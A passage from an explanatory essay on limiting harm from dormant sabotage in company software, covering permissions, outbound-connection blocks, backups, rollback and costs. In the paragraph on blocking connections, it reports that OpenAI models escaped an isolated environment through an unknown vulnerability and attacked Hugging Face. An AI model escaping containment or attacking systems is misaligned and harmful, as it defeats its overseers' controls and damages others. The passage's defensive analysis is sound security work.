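The illustrative value of 0.5% used so far is close to the figures for espionage and IBM's breaches, but it is probably too optimistic for dormant sabotage. An intruder who steals data has to log in, copy files and send them somewhere, and each step can attract attention, while dormant code does nothing. Like the court records, these averages also leave out undiscovered cases.

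### Limiting the damage from sabotage nobody finds

A company can reduce the harm from sabotage without finding it. Suppose the payload in a program has a 34% chance of firing, as in the original example, and would cost the company one million euros if it did. The expected loss is 340,000 euros. If the company limits the damage to a tenth of that million, the expected loss falls to 34,000 euros. To get the same result from the checkpoint review alone, it would have to raise the catch rate from 46% to about 95%.

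Narrow permissions are one way to limit the damage from a dormant payload. A billing program, for example, has to read meter data and write bills, but it doesn't need to delete old invoices or log in to other servers. If the operating system forbids these actions, a payload that attempts them fails, whatever its trigger. The logic bomb that one contractor planted at Fannie Mae could have wiped 4,000 servers because it could reach all of them. Permissions would not stop a payload that adds a surcharge to bills, however, since writing bills is the program's job.

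A company can also block a server's outbound connections except to addresses on an approved list. The SolarWinds backdoor needed instructions from its operators, which it couldn't have received on a server that was unable to reach them. The company has to test the block from the inside. In Anthropic's incidents, neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the internet connection was open. Even a working block may not stop a capable attacker. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face got out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Blocking connections also doesn't stop a payload that deletes files on its own machine.

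A company can recover deleted data from backups if the backups survive. Mandiant reports that ransomware groups now search for backups and destroy them before making demands. It recommends keeping copies that are offline or unalterable, and that the company's ordinary administrator accounts can't reach. Tim Lloyd and Roger Duronio were administrators, so the same precaution makes sense against insiders.

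Dormant sabotage can also contaminate backups. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and the payload waited 90 days before triggering, every backup contains the payload. Restoring one brings back a program whose trigger date has passed, so the payload may run again immediately. The company therefore needs to keep old versions of its programs for much longer than daily copies of its data, so that it can combine yesterday's data with last year's program. Mandiant advises doing such repairs in an isolated environment, where staff can check the restored system before reconnecting it.

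Quickly rolling a program back to an earlier version limits harm that builds up over time. The surcharge costs customers 800 euros a day, so they lose 24,000 euros if the company takes 30 days to roll back. Staff can practise the rollback beforehand. They also have to make sure the old program can still read the new data, or the rollback may cause a failure.

### Costs, and harm that nobody can undo

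Few organisations can afford every check on every system. Rereading a million lines of code would take 5,000 hours and, at 100 euros an hour, cost 500,000 euros. That is worth paying if it lowers the chance of a 50-million-euro loss by more than one percentage point, but not for a program that could do little damage. Testing a copy of a program with its clock set forward costs much less once the copy exists, because a machine does most of the work, so a company can test many more programs this way. Narrow permissions take up staff time whenever a legitimate program needs access that it doesn't have.

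Much of this spending also protects against ordinary mistakes, which makes it easier to justify. The Ponemon Institute puts the average yearly cost of insider incidents at $19.5 million per organisation, of which negligence accounts for $10.3 million. It also estimates that an insider-risk programme saves $8.2 million a year. It did the study with DTEX Systems, which sells software for this purpose, so the savings estimate deserves some caution. But backups and rollback help whether an employee deleted files by accident or on purpose.

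Backups can't make stolen medical records secret again, and they can't undo sabotage that injures people or destroys equipment. If a company's logs no longer cover the period of a theft, it may have to tell customers to assume the worst, as Mandiant points out. When harm can't be undone, finding the payload a day after it fires is too late, and money is better spent on checks before each irreversible step, such as a second person's approval or a physical limit that software can't override.

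Monitoring would not reveal the contractor's false report on the water pipes for years, and by the time the pipes burst, there would be no earlier version to return to. The company could make the decision easier to reverse. It could postpone replacing the pipes in one district only, keep the replacement budget for the others, and dig up a few old pipes every year to measure their walls. Long before they burst, pipes that will last twenty-five years should have visibly thinner walls than pipes that will last forty.
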